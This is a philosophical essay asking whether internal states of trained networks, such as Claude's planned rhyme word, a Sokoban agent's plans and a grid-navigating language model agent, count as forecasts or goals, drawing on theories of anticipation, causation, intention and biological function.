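The Sokoban agent is the clearest example of Rosen's idea in these networks. Its extension kernels lengthen a route by several squares before the agent makes one move, so they are literally a model that runs ahead of the events it represents. The "rabbit" state fits less clearly. It represents an ending, but nobody has shown that Claude forms that state by stepping through the words between the line break and the ending. The couplet may therefore not qualify under a strict reading of "predictive model".

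Rosen did make claims that go further. One is that anticipation differs in kind from reaction, because a feedback system corrects an error after it has occurred, whereas a system with a model can prevent it. This is a real difference in what the systems can do, although Rosenblueth and colleagues had already described part of it with the example of a cat that runs to where the mouse will be. The difference is in the kind of information a present mechanism uses, and it does not require influence from the future.

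In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen argued that organisms are organised in a way that no computer can fully simulate, and that an account of this organisation can legitimately include final causes. This argument may hold for organisms, but it cannot explain the trained networks, because a computer carries out every step of what they do. If they meet the 1985 definition, anticipation in that sense does not depend on anything uncomputable.

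### Weak and strong anticipation

Daniel Dubois, who developed Rosen's ideas mathematically, distinguished weak from strong anticipation. In weak anticipation, a system uses a model to forecast events. In strong anticipation, the system's own dynamics produce the anticipation, without a separate forecast. The stronger kind sounds closer to influence from the future, and some of Dubois's equations seem to contain it. In one, the next state appears on both sides:

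*x*(*t* + 1) = *ax*(*t*)(1 − *x*(*t* + 1))

The appearance goes away once we solve for the next state:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *ax*(*t*) / (1 + *ax*(*t*))

With *a* = 3 and *x*(*t*) = 0.5, the second equation gives a next state of 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Putting 0.6 into the right-hand side of the first equation also gives 0.6, so the two agree. The first equation describes a condition that the next state must satisfy, and the second shows how to compute that state from the present one.

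Stepp and Turvey (2010), in *On Strong Anticipation*, put more weight on systems that get ahead of others because of how they are connected. Their main example is anticipating synchronisation, which Henning Voss had described in 2000. A simplified version has a leader that follows the rule *x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*x*(*t*)), and a follower that obeys

*y*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*y*(*t*)) + *k*(*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1))

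The last term compares the leader's present state with the follower's previous one. It is zero when the follower is exactly one step ahead, so the follower can stay there.

Suppose the leader counts in twos, giving 4, 6, 8, 10, while the follower gives 6, 8, 10, 12. If someone changes the leader's third number from 8 to 20, the follower's second number is still 8, because the follower produced it one step earlier. The follower starts to adjust only after it receives the 20. It had been ahead because the leader's sequence was regular.

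Strong anticipation is therefore also ordinary forward causation. The two definitions classify the couplet differently. It counts as strong anticipation by Dubois's test because the state at the line break is part of the process that produces the ending, rather than an outside forecast of it. Stepp and Turvey's definition excludes internal models, and a state that stands for "rabbit" seems to be the sort of thing they wanted to exclude. Under either definition, the state at the line break affects the ending, and the ending does not affect the earlier state.

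### Goals as constraints

Another defense of a special role for goals is that they act differently from ordinary causes. Alicia Juarrero, in *Dynamics in Action* (1999), argues that philosophers have wrongly pictured every cause as a push, like one billiard ball striking another. She says an intention works as a constraint that changes which of a person's possible movements are likely, while the muscles and nerves supply the push. Terrence Deacon, in *Incomplete Nature* (2011), also makes constraint central, and understands it as the absence of possibilities. In an engine, for example, expanding gas drives the piston because the cylinder keeps it from expanding in other directions.

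Juarrero takes her idea of constraint partly from information theory, which makes it easy to apply to a language model. In English text, the letter "q" constrains what comes next, because "u" becomes far more likely than usual. We can measure the freedom that remains by the entropy of the probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

In a toy example, a model gives four possible next words the same score after "His hunger was", so each has a probability of 25% and the entropy is 2 bits. A "rabbit" state adds 3 to the score for one of the words, "like", and leaves the other scores alone. Softmax then gives "like" a probability of 87% and each of the others about 4%, and the entropy falls to 0.76 bits.

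The state has constrained the next word in Juarrero's sense by adding a number to one word's score, which is as close to a push as anything in a network gets. The other three words became less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. "Constraint" and "push" thus describe the same event, the first by the resulting pattern and the second by how the network produced it. Deacon's absences also add nothing to the explanation here, since the toy model's arithmetic uses the scores that are present, and the other words' low probabilities result from that arithmetic.

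In one respect, the state at the line break is more like a constraint than like one billiard ball hitting another. Every later pass can read it, so it can shape many words without supplying any of them by itself, much as a cylinder guides every stroke of a piston. The weights are even more like a cylinder, because they stay the same throughout and determine what each state can lead to. But they are also the same for every couplet, so they cannot explain why this line leads to "rabbit" and another to "meadow".

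Juarrero and Deacon also say that a whole can constrain its own parts. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected to one version of this, in which a whole acts on the parts that make it up at that moment. He argued that those parts would already have to be in place for the whole to exist. The experiments on Claude do not depend on that version, because the "rabbit" feature affects activations in later layers and at later positions, not the ones that make it up at the line break.

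### Whether the exact activations leave the feature anything to do

Kim had another argument that applies even when the effect comes later. The exclusion argument, which he set out in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), is about mental states and the brain, but it carries over directly to a feature and the activations that carry it:

1. Whether the "rabbit" feature is active depends entirely on the exact activations. It cannot change unless they do.
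2. The exact activations, together with the weights and the tokens, are enough to fix the probability of every next word.
3. If one thing is already enough to produce an effect, nothing else that happens at the same time is also a cause of it, unless the effect has two independent causes, like a man whom two assassins shoot at once.
4. The feature and its activations are not independent in that way.

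The feature therefore causes nothing unless it is identical to the activations. The second premise is a conjecture about physics in the case of brains, but it is hardly open to doubt for a network, because the program specifies the whole calculation.

Kim himself left room for the exception. A particular occurrence of the feature, in this run and at this line break, may be nothing more than a part of the activations, and then it does not compete with them. If we write the state as

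*h* = *cv* + *r*

where *v* is the "rabbit" direction, *c* is the amount of it and *r* is everything else, then *c* is one component of *h* and can have effects as a component. This answer is convincing for one run. It does not quite cover the general claim that representing "rabbit" makes the model write certain words, because many different activations could represent "rabbit".

In 2003, Ned Block raised the more general worry that the exclusion argument proves too much. If exact activations exclude features as causes, then voltages in a chip should exclude activations, and whatever lies below the voltages should exclude them too. If there is no lowest level, then nothing at any level causes anything. Kim replied to this worry, but it at least shows that exclusion is no special reason to distrust features while trusting activations.

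In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo argues against the third premise. He imagines a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet was enough to make it peck, but we would be wrong to say that it pecked because the triangle was *scarlet*, since it would also have pecked at a crimson one. Red is the better candidate for the cause because it is proportional to the effect, meaning that it includes what the pecking required and leaves out what made no difference.

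Suppose a model writes "like" whenever *c*, the strength of "rabbit" in *h*, is above 2, and in this run *c* is 3.17. The exact state was enough to produce "like", but so was any other state with *c* above 2, and if *c* had been 2 or lower, the model would have written something else. The proportional cause is therefore the strong activation of "rabbit", not the full list of numbers in *h*.

Proportionality can favour a cause more specific or less specific than the "rabbit" feature, depending on which effect we want to explain. If the effect is that "like" had a probability of exactly 41.37%, almost every number in *h* matters, so the exact activations are the proportional cause. If the effect is just that the model wrote "like", the proportional cause may be less specific than a plan for "rabbit", because a plan to end with "fox" might also have led to "like a starving". The proportional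 cause of "like" would then be a planned comparison with a hungry animal, even though the cause of the last word was a plan for "rabbit". Suppressing "rabbit" led to a phrase suited to "habit", which shows that the two plans differ in their effects, but not how specific the plan for "like" had to be.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that, roughly, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* while other relevant causes stay fixed. Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that this account makes the exclusion problem worse. To test the feature, an experimenter would have to change it while holding its exact activations fixed, which is impossible. Woodward replied in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2015) that this requirement is misplaced. We should hold fixed only what could vary independently of *X*, and the activations that make up a feature cannot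 vary independently of it.

This seems right, and it matches what experimenters do. Drug trials, for example, are accepted even though researchers can't give patients a drug while keeping all their molecules the same. Woodward adds that a higher-level description is adequate if, once we have set its value, further differences in the lower-level details make no difference to the effect. Unlike the exclusion argument, this condition can be tested experimentally.

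### Interventions that would separate the two

An experimenter can change either *c* or *r* while keeping the other fixed. The other tests in the table vary what carries the representation, or which word it represents.

| What changes | What stays the same | Result if the planned word makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The amount of "rabbit" | The rest of the state | The words before the ending change |
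| The rest of the state, using values from other couplets | The amount of "rabbit" | The line differs but still leads up to "rabbit" |
| The activations that carry "rabbit", for example by using those the model forms for the same word in French | The planned word | The line still leads up to "rabbit" |
| The planned word, from "rabbit" to "fox" | The rest of the state | "Fox" ends the line, and "like" survives only if it depended on something broader than "rabbit" |

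If the line stopped leading up to "rabbit" in the second or third test, the exact activations would matter in a way that the description "planning to write rabbit" leaves out. The second test would need to use natural values of *r*, because an arbitrary change might break the model. The experimenter would also have to check each line without its last word, as Hanna and Ameisen did, to see whether the model now reaches "rabbit" more easily.

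Experiments have covered the first test fairly well. The swap of "fight" and "light" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the cleanest example, because it left the rest of each state unchanged.

The evidence on the second test is partial. Lindsey and colleagues succeeded with planted words across 25 poems, which shows that the effect does not depend on one particular *r*, but they counted only the endings and did not check whether the lines led up to them. Kim and Lee's experiment with invented words has almost exactly the right design, because they controlled one direction while the rest of each embedding varied. But that direction was in a word the model had been given to translate, not in a plan for a word it had yet to write.

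No published experiment seems to have applied the third test to a planned rhyme. The "green" feature responds to misspellings of the word, which suggests that different inputs can lead to the same internal state, but does not show that different internal states representing "green" would make the model prepare for the word in the same way. Anthropic's researchers planted the same feature each time, so their results don't show whether the effect depends on what the feature represents or on the particular direction that carries it.

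## Whether the represented outcome is a forecast or a goal

A state that represents "rabbit" and helps produce "rabbit" might be an expectation about how the line will end or a goal of ending it that way. Expectation is the more obvious reading for a language model, because training scores it on its predictions. The difference has practical consequences. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has war as its goal, though both represent a war.

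### Direction of fit

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins by distinguishing a prediction that one will do something from an expression of intention to do it. The same sentence can be either. Someone who says "I am going to fail in this exam" may be estimating their chances, or may have decided to fail.

Anscombe's best-known illustration, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, uses two lists. A man shops from one list while a detective follows him and writes down what goes into his basket. If both lists have butter on them but the basket contains margarine, the shopper made a mistake in shopping and should change the basket, while the detective should change his list. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's list, and an intention is like the shopper's.

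During training, a language model is in the detective's position. The text already exists, and when the model gives the next word a low probability, training changes the weights, not the text. When the model writes, its output becomes the text. If the state at the line break represents "rabbit" but the model ends the line with "habit", the model cannot revise the state and usually doesn't revise the word either. A single couplet therefore lacks the correction that distinguished the two lists.

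If the "rabbit" state is a goal, that must be because of how the rest of the system uses it, so examining the state more closely would not show whether it is one. When a user types the second line, the state can only be a forecast of what the user will write, but exactly the same numbers help produce the line when the model writes it.

Frost (2012) calls direction of fit a "hopeless idea" because it presents thought and action as symmetrical when they are not, and prefers to explain Anscombe's distinction by the norms that govern each activity. The objection has some force, since a failed forecast and an unfulfilled wish involve the same mismatch between mind and world and differ only in which of the two should change. A network's activations contain no such norm, but an experimenter can still observe which one does change, and that is the most useful thing to take from Anscombe's two lists.

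### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some forecasts influence what they forecast. If enough depositors expect their bank to fail and withdraw their money, it fails. Their expectation helps cause the failure, even though they mean it only as a prediction.

Suppose the line ends in "rabbit" 90% of the time when the state at the line break represents "rabbit", and in "habit" 90% of the time when it represents "habit". Either forecast would be equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. The philosopher David Velleman calls the human version of this situation epistemic freedom. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that someone may be able to affirm any of several incompatible propositions about what they will do, and be right whichever they affirm.

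Velleman concludes that an intention is a kind of belief. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he defines an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation that is motivated by a desire for its fulfilment and represents itself as an expectation of this kind. Someone who intends to have soup for lunch believes that they will have it, and will have it because of that belief. On this view, a single state can be both a forecast and a goal.

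The desire requirement is meant to exclude cases such as the insomniac in the notes, who believes that he will not fall asleep, is kept awake by that belief, and knows it, but doesn't intend to stay awake. Similarly, a language model continuing a clumsy poem might predict that the poet will miss the rhyme, and so write a line that doesn't rhyme, without having any state that favours missing it.

Claude's "rabbit" state fits the first part of the definition fairly well, since the line usually ended with the planted word. The second part is harder to establish. Rhyme features activated "rabbit", which looks a little like wanting a rhyme and choosing a word to supply it, but those features could equally be a forecast that couplets rhyme. The question of forecast or goal therefore applies to the rhyme features too. As for the third part, nobody has found a state in Claude that represents itself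 as the cause of the line ending in "rabbit". Velleman's view thus answers the objection that a prediction cannot also be a goal, but it does not show that the "rabbit" state is one.

One objection to this view is that it is unclear how anyone could form such a self-fulfilling belief. We normally form beliefs on evidence, and there is no evidence for a self-fulfilling belief until someone holds it. The MIT notes attribute this worry to the philosopher Rae Langton, and mention William James's example of a dangerous leap that confidence helps a person to make. The person could notice that confidence would help and still not feel confident. This is less of a problem for a network, because its weights can produce a "rabbit" state even if nothing makes "rabbit" a more likely ending than "habit".

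Another objection is that people can intend to do things they do not expect to do. In an example of Michael Bratman's, someone intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he is absent-minded, and so doesn't believe that he will stop. Clark takes a middle position in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, arguing that intending to do something always involves believing that one will do it, but that the intention is not even partly the belief. The dispute affects what experimenters should look for. One state at the line break could be enough if Velleman is right, but if Clark is right, there should be a second state or process besides the forecast, and interventions on "rabbit" features alone would not reveal it.

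### Four observable differences

Interfering with the outcome should show whether a network's representation of it is a forecast or a goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise them. Four kinds of interference seem most useful for the networks discussed so far.

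One test is to block the route to the outcome. A system that is only forecasting should then rate the outcome less likely, while a system with a goal should look for another route. The Sokoban agent looked for another route when researchers put a wall across its path, although the published cases are selected examples. The experiments on Leela used altered boards that spoiled the winning move, but did not check whether the network found another path to the same checkmate. Jenner's unpublished test comes closer. When Leela lost one of two routes to checkmate, its estimate of its chances stayed high, as if the win were the goal and each line only a means to it. But that estimate is a forecast by design, and the test did not check whether Leela changed its move.

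For a couplet, the experimenter could type an opening for the second line that leaves no room for "like a starving" and count how often Claude still ends the line with "rabbit". No published experiment seems to have done this. The experiments with planted words show that Claude adapts its wording to a new ending, but they don't test whether it finds new wording for the original one.

The second test is to force the system off course and see whether it returns without further intervention. The Sokoban agent usually recovered when given a worse plan, but the rest of its memory still held the original plan, which complicates the result. No one appears to have tried this test on Leela. Leela has no memory, so even if it headed for the same checkmate after a forced detour, it would not be returning to a plan it had stored.

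Hanna and Ameisen ran a test close to this one on couplets. After they stopped steering, the Qwen-3 models finished the altered lines with the original rhyme more often than not. These models get the rhyme from the first line, which was still in the prompt, so the result doesn't establish persistence. A better test would use a first line with two equally good rhymes and check whether the model returned to the particular word it had represented.

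Third, the experimenter can make a better outcome available. A system with a goal should switch to the new outcome because it is better, while a forecaster should switch only if it is more likely. The Sokoban agent sometimes took a newly opened shortcut, but a shortcut is a better route to the same outcome. Testing for a switch between outcomes would require targets with different rewards, and the agent's training rewarded all targets equally. Leela carries no plan from one turn to the next that it could abandon. Within a single forward pass, it sometimes does the opposite of switching to a better outcome, abandoning a winning move that a middle layer had ranked first.

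In the couplets, Claude wrote toward an injected "green" even where a rhyming word would have made a better ending. This is only weak evidence that it was following a forecast rather than a goal, because the injection may have been too strong to override, and people also stick to intentions when slightly better options turn up.

The last test, the closest to Anscombe's lists, is to make the outcome fail and see what the system corrects. Chalmers suggests that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees while aiming at 70, and the gap between the two turns on the heating. In Sokoban, an experimenter could move a finished box off its target. The agent would probably push it back, given its training, but the published studies do not seem to include this test. Leela has no memory, so it has no earlier representation to compare with the result. With Claude, an experimenter could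 type "piano" in place of "rabbit" and see whether the model repairs the line, works back to the rhyme, or carries on as if nothing were wrong. This also seems untested.

Even a system that passed all four tests might be forecasting someone else's goal. A determined poet would reword a blocked line, recover from an interruption and fix a missed rhyme, so a model that predicted such a poet accurately would do all these things too. Whether the goal would then belong to the model depends on which theory of purpose one accepts, and under some theories the answer depends on how an observer interprets the system.

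### A language-model agent on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to combine tests of behaviour with a search for internal representations, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid one move at a time, and it received the whole grid as text.

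The grids came in five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six densities of walls, from an open room to a maze. The researchers made ten grids for each combination, ran the agent ten times on each, and stopped any run that reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest route. A standard search program computed the optimal moves for comparison.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% without walls to 66.6% in mazes. We can learn little about the goal from this, because someone who badly wants to leave a maze also makes more mistakes in a harder one. Performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated, reflected or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, which is more informative. The agent was evidently heading for the goal square itself rather than a particular part of the grid.

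Three other sets of grids contained a key. In the first, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In the second, the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. In the third, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

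Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A forecaster might behave this way, because players in most games pick up keys. But agents with goals also get distracted, so the result fits both readings.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations just before it began to reason, to see what it represented. Given a square's coordinates, each probe classified the square as open or as containing the agent, the goal or a wall. A small non-linear network was right about 70% of the time, while linear probes reached at most about 39%. The non-linear probe labelled the true goal square correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but it also labelled many nearby squares as the goal. Its single most likely goal square was correct on 80% of the smallest grids and 20% of the largest, although the average error was less than two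 steps.

They then checked the agent's mistakes against the decoded map and found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the map. They infer that many failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. The reasoning is sound in principle, because an agent can pursue a goal and still move the wrong way if its map is wrong. But the figure needs a comparison with chance. In open space, two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so many wrong moves will be optimal on a slightly inaccurate map by luck. Overall, the agent's moves also matched the real grid somewhat better than the decoded one. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single position each for the goal and the agent. Allowing several candidate positions improved the match, but some improvement was inevitable because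 more moves then counted as optimal.

Another decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those after it. For longer sequences the earlier activations were better, and from them the decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵), but this baseline is easy to beat because routes often continue in one direction for several squares. The sample is also small, since 7.3% of the 300 test runs is only about 22. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the general layout toward the next move.

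The causal evidence is the weakest. In preliminary experiments, the researchers patched in activations from grids where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. Patching one layer at the positions the probes had read was ineffective. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it does not establish that the decoded map or route guides the agent.

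Even a causal map would not show whether the represented outcome is a forecast or a goal, because someone who only wanted to predict the agent would also need to represent the goal square. The grids stayed the same throughout each run. Adding a wall or moving the agent partway through a run would provide the first two tests described above.

### From internal states to beliefs and desires

Chalmers distinguishes the concepts, propositions and attitudes that an experimenter might find in a network. "Rabbit" is a concept. The claim that the line will end in "rabbit" is a proposition, which can be true or false. Expecting it to be true and aiming to make it true are different attitudes to that proposition. He argues that finding concepts is not enough to identify a network's attitudes, because the same concepts can occur in opposite propositions, and the same proposition can be believed, desired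 or merely supposed.

The interventions on Claude give some evidence that a "rabbit" feature at the line break represents a proposition about how the line will end, and not only the concept of a rabbit, since it specifically affects the end of the line. But the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active together. A person can't sensibly believe or intend that a line will end in both words, though they can give each some probability or keep both in mind as options. These features may therefore correspond to neither a belief nor an intention until later in the line, when the model's choice of words favours one of them.

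Attitudes are harder still, because expectations and preferences combine in what a system does. Suppose a model chooses each ending *w* with probability

*P*(*w*) = *p*(*w*)*e*^*u*(*w*) / Σ *p*(*w*′)*e*^*u*(*w*′)

where *p* is how likely it expects the ending to be and *u* is how strongly it favours it. If the model writes "rabbit" 80% of the time and "habit" 20%, it might simply expect them at those rates and favour neither. Or it might expect them equally and favour "rabbit" by a factor of four, since (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8. The outputs are the same.

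A common form of reinforcement learning rewards a language model but penalises it for departing from its original predictions. The formula describes the ideal result of this training, with *p* as the original predictions and *u* as the reward scaled by the size of the penalty. Comparing the model before and after training is a natural way to separate *p* from *u*. But the finished network only has to compute the product, so it need not store an expectation and a preference in separate places.

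Chalmers allows that belief and desire may be too crude for these systems and that researchers may need new categories. A state that forecasts an ending and also brings it about might belong to one of them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but leave open whether they also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They think this depends mainly on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal, and a plan that lasts for one line of verse is weak evidence of that stability.

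The Sokoban agent is easier to describe in these terms. Chalmers suggests that a network's current attitudes are in its activations and its standing attitudes are in its weights. The agent's path channels hold what it is about to do with each box. The kernels that start routes beside boxes and targets are its nearest thing to a standing aim, because they produce new routes on every level. Researchers could identify both because they had traced how the weights build and use a plan. The attribution graphs for Claude don't explain why the model attends to the line break from the end of the line, and that explanation is much of what we would need to tell how it uses "rabbit".

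## Which theories of natural purpose apply to these networks

Philosophers have given several incompatible accounts of what it means to act for a goal. Whether a model has a goal, or only predicts the writing of a poet who has one, depends on which account is correct.

Most theories of natural purpose try to naturalize it, which means explaining it with facts that don't already include purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, the biologist Ernst Mayr counted a special life force and causation from the future among the reasons why talk of purpose is controversial. Naturalistic theories use neither. They explain behaviour only by past and present causes, and differ over which of these causes make it purposeful.

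Allen and Bekoff (1994) also rule out any appeal, direct or indirect, to the motives of a conscious designer. This condition needs care here because networks have designers. Anthropic's engineers presumably wanted Claude to write good verse, so rhyming is one of its purposes, as telling the time is a purpose of a clock. But no engineer wanted this particular line to end in "rabbit". If that ending was a goal the model acted for, something other than the engineers' motives must explain why.

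### A state about the goal

Andrew Woodfield argued in *Teleology* (1976) that, in the central case, having a goal means wanting something. Behaviour is purposive when the want and a belief that the behaviour will help together cause it. He extended the idea to machines and simple animals that have an internal state sufficiently like a want. That state must be about the goal and must produce the behaviour.

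The couplet comes close to meeting this condition. The state at the line break stands for "rabbit", and when researchers suppressed it, the model dropped the comparison that led up to that word. The experiments leave open whether the state is enough like a want, that is, whether it is a goal rather than a forecast.

A common objection is that the theory is circular. It explains the purpose of the behaviour by the content of a state, but something has to make that state about "rabbit". According to many naturalistic accounts of representation, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A function is a kind of purpose, so on these accounts the theory seems to explain purpose in terms of purpose.

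The reply is that these are purposes of different things. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it has no goals. If a theory of function can explain what a component of a network is for without assuming that the network has goals, a theory of representation can build on it without being circular. An account of representation built this way therefore also requires a theory of function.

Woodfield's condition also needs a clause about how the state causes the behaviour, because a want can cause the right behaviour in the wrong way. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man whose weight he is holding on a rope, and this want so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. He gets what he wanted, but he did not let go in order to get it. Similarly, a state for "light" might produce "morning" because the two words are associated, and not because "morning" leads up to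 "light".

### Wright's formula

Larry Wright made that clause the whole of his theory, which he set out for functions in 1973 and for behaviour in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). Something does *B* for the sake of *G* if:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The formula does not refer to wants or representations. It also excludes the network that counts in twos. That network's output of 6 meets the first condition, because it tends to bring about 12 three steps later. But the network would have added two to its input whatever followed, so the fact that 6 leads to 12 does not explain why the network outputs 6.

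For the couplet, *B* is writing "like a starving" and *G* is ending the line with "rabbit". The phrase makes "rabbit" more likely, so the first condition holds. The second condition is that the model wrote the phrase *because* the phrase tends to lead to "rabbit", and it is harder to say what could make this true.

One candidate is training. Suppose the training text included this same couplet. At "was", the model gave some probability to "like", but the text supplied "like" regardless of that probability. The model's prediction therefore had no effect on whether "rabbit" followed, and the loss on "rabbit" could not reward that prediction. That loss could reward the state at the line break, which later positions read, but only the loss on "like" directly rewarded predicting "like". Predicting that "rabbit" is coming helps a model predict "like" because human writers often put such phrases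 before such words.

Next-word training thus meets Wright's second condition only indirectly. Human poets wrote comparisons because comparisons lead up to the words they wanted, and the model learned the resulting pattern. Rewarding the model for its own couplets would meet the condition directly, since the model would become more likely to write "like" partly because of what followed when it had done so before. Claude 3.5 Haiku, like other chat models, was trained further after next-word prediction, but nobody has shown that rewards helped to form the mechanism it uses in its couplets.

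The other candidate is a mechanism that responds, within a single run, to which steps lead to which results. The Sokoban agent has one, since it stopped planning pushes along a route once a wall kept them from leading to the target. To test for such a mechanism in a couplet, an experimenter would have to keep "rabbit" as the planned word and change which phrases lead to it, for example with a prompt in which animals always appear after "cousin to a". The published experiments mostly change the planned word instead and observe the effect on the phrase.

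Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 that Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, retells Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. By Wright's formula, the leak's function is to poison people, which seems absurd. The usual response is to count an effect as a function only if it has a certain kind of history, above all one of natural selection.

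### What training selects

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Garson have developed this response. On a selected-effects theory, the function of a trait is whatever earlier traits of its kind did that caused them to be selected. Hearts are for pumping, not thumping, because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and thumping did not. The leak has no ancestors that did better than other leaks, so nothing similar explains why it persists.

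Goldstein and Levinstein extend the theory to language models by treating training as a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. But training usually adjusts a single network, whereas selection normally works on a population in which some members leave more copies or last longer than others. Garson's definition requires such a population.

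Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that the likeness is more than superficial. They describe a simple learner that tries responses at random and gives more weight to those that succeed. On average, such a learner changes the probability *p*(*w*) of a response *w* in proportion to

*p*(*w*)(*r*(*w*) − *r̄*)

where *r*(*w*) is the reward for that response and *r̄* is the average reward. Biologists use the same formula for the share of one type in a population, with *r* as reproductive success.

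The comparison suits reinforcement learning better than next-word training. When a model learns from text, the average change in the score of a word is proportional to

*q*(*w*) − *p*(*w*)

where *q*(*w*) is how often the word occurs in that context. Suppose a model gives "rabbit" and "habit" 50% each as the ending of some line. If poets in the training text chose "rabbit" 60% of the time, next-word training stops once the model gives it 60%. If "rabbit" earned a reward of 2 and "habit" a reward of 1, the learner in the first formula would go on favouring "rabbit" until it had almost all the probability. Only this second process resembles a fitter type taking over a population.

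But training may not need to count as selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that on some prominent theories, learning alone can give a state its function. Butlin agrees, and notes that in both learning and selection, something produces outputs that affect an environment, and feedback determines which of its features persist. A feature then has the function of bringing about the effect that made it persist. This seems a more promising basis for assigning functions to trained networks, since it describes what training does without assuming a population that doesn't exist.

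#### To rhyme or to reduce prediction error

Even if training confers functions, it may be unclear which ones. A toad snaps at small dark moving things, most of which have been flies. Selection would have favoured the state that triggers the snap whether its function was to detect flies or to detect small dark moving things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) traces this complaint about selection histories to the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

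The "rabbit" state has at least three candidate functions: to produce a rhyme, to predict the word that comes next in the text at the end of the line, and to reduce the loss. We can set the last aside because every feature that training favours reduces the loss, just as every trait that natural selection favours contributes to reproduction, and hearts still have the more specific function of pumping blood. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions that it performs by doing so. They suggest, more speculatively, that a model trained on records of a game could acquire the function of predicting legal moves, because learning the rules is the most efficient way to reduce its errors.

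A similar argument could apply to verse, where learning to anticipate rhymes reduces errors on the last words of lines. The resulting function would be to *predict* rhymes, because the training text already had its ending and the model had to match it. If a poet in the training data failed to rhyme, a state that led the model to expect the non-rhyming word performed its function well.

The theories also differ on what the state is about. Millikan looks at what the users of a state need from it. Later positions use the state at the line break to predict the ending, so on her theory the state is about the coming word. Neander looks at what a state has the function of responding to. The coming word cannot cause anything at the line break, where the state responds to the sound of the first line, so on her theory it would represent "grab it" and not "rabbit". But Neander developed her account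 mainly for perception, and it may not suit states about the future.

#### How further training changes a function

Grzankowski and colleagues emphasise that functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy, because its makers altered the product to suit children. WD-40 remains a water displacer even though people use it as a lubricant, because its makers did not adapt it to that use. They argue that language models resemble Play-Doh, since companies train them further to answer questions, give advice and make jokes.

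By this standard, the base version of Gemma 3 27B resembles WD-40 when it writes verse. People can use its predictions to produce couplets, but nobody has optimised it for that. A model rewarded for good couplets would have the function of producing them. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly conclude that rewarding a model for accurate answers gives it the function of stating facts. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also states that functions directed at things in the world are hard to find in next-word training. That difficulty matters less for rhyme, because rhyme is a property of the text, which is what the training measures.

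Alternatively, the "rabbit" state may have no function. If it first appeared at the line break only because all positions share the same weights, it began as a by-product, like the thumping sound of a heart. It would gain a function once training preserved it because of its effect on later predictions.

#### Functions without goals

Butlin distinguishes functions from goals. A heart has a function, so it can work well or badly, but it is not an agent. He argues that a system has goals only if it learned to produce its outputs for what they make possible later. This requires that its outputs affected its later inputs during training and that the training was sensitive to this effect.

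On this account, a model trained only to predict the next word has no goals. Butlin considers whether such a model might select words based partly on which words could follow, which is close to what the couplet experiments later found. He denies that this would be agency if the model did it solely to predict the next word. The Sokoban agent does have goals, because a push changes the board it receives as its next input and training credited its moves with later rewards. A model rewarded for whole couplets would seem to have goals for the same reason.

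Leela is harder to classify. Butlin holds that a network trained to copy an agent's moves is not an agent, because the copying is insensitive to why those moves were good. Leela's policy learned by copying the results of a search. But the search used the same network, and the resulting games supplied the next round of training data, so the process as a whole was sensitive to the consequences of moves.

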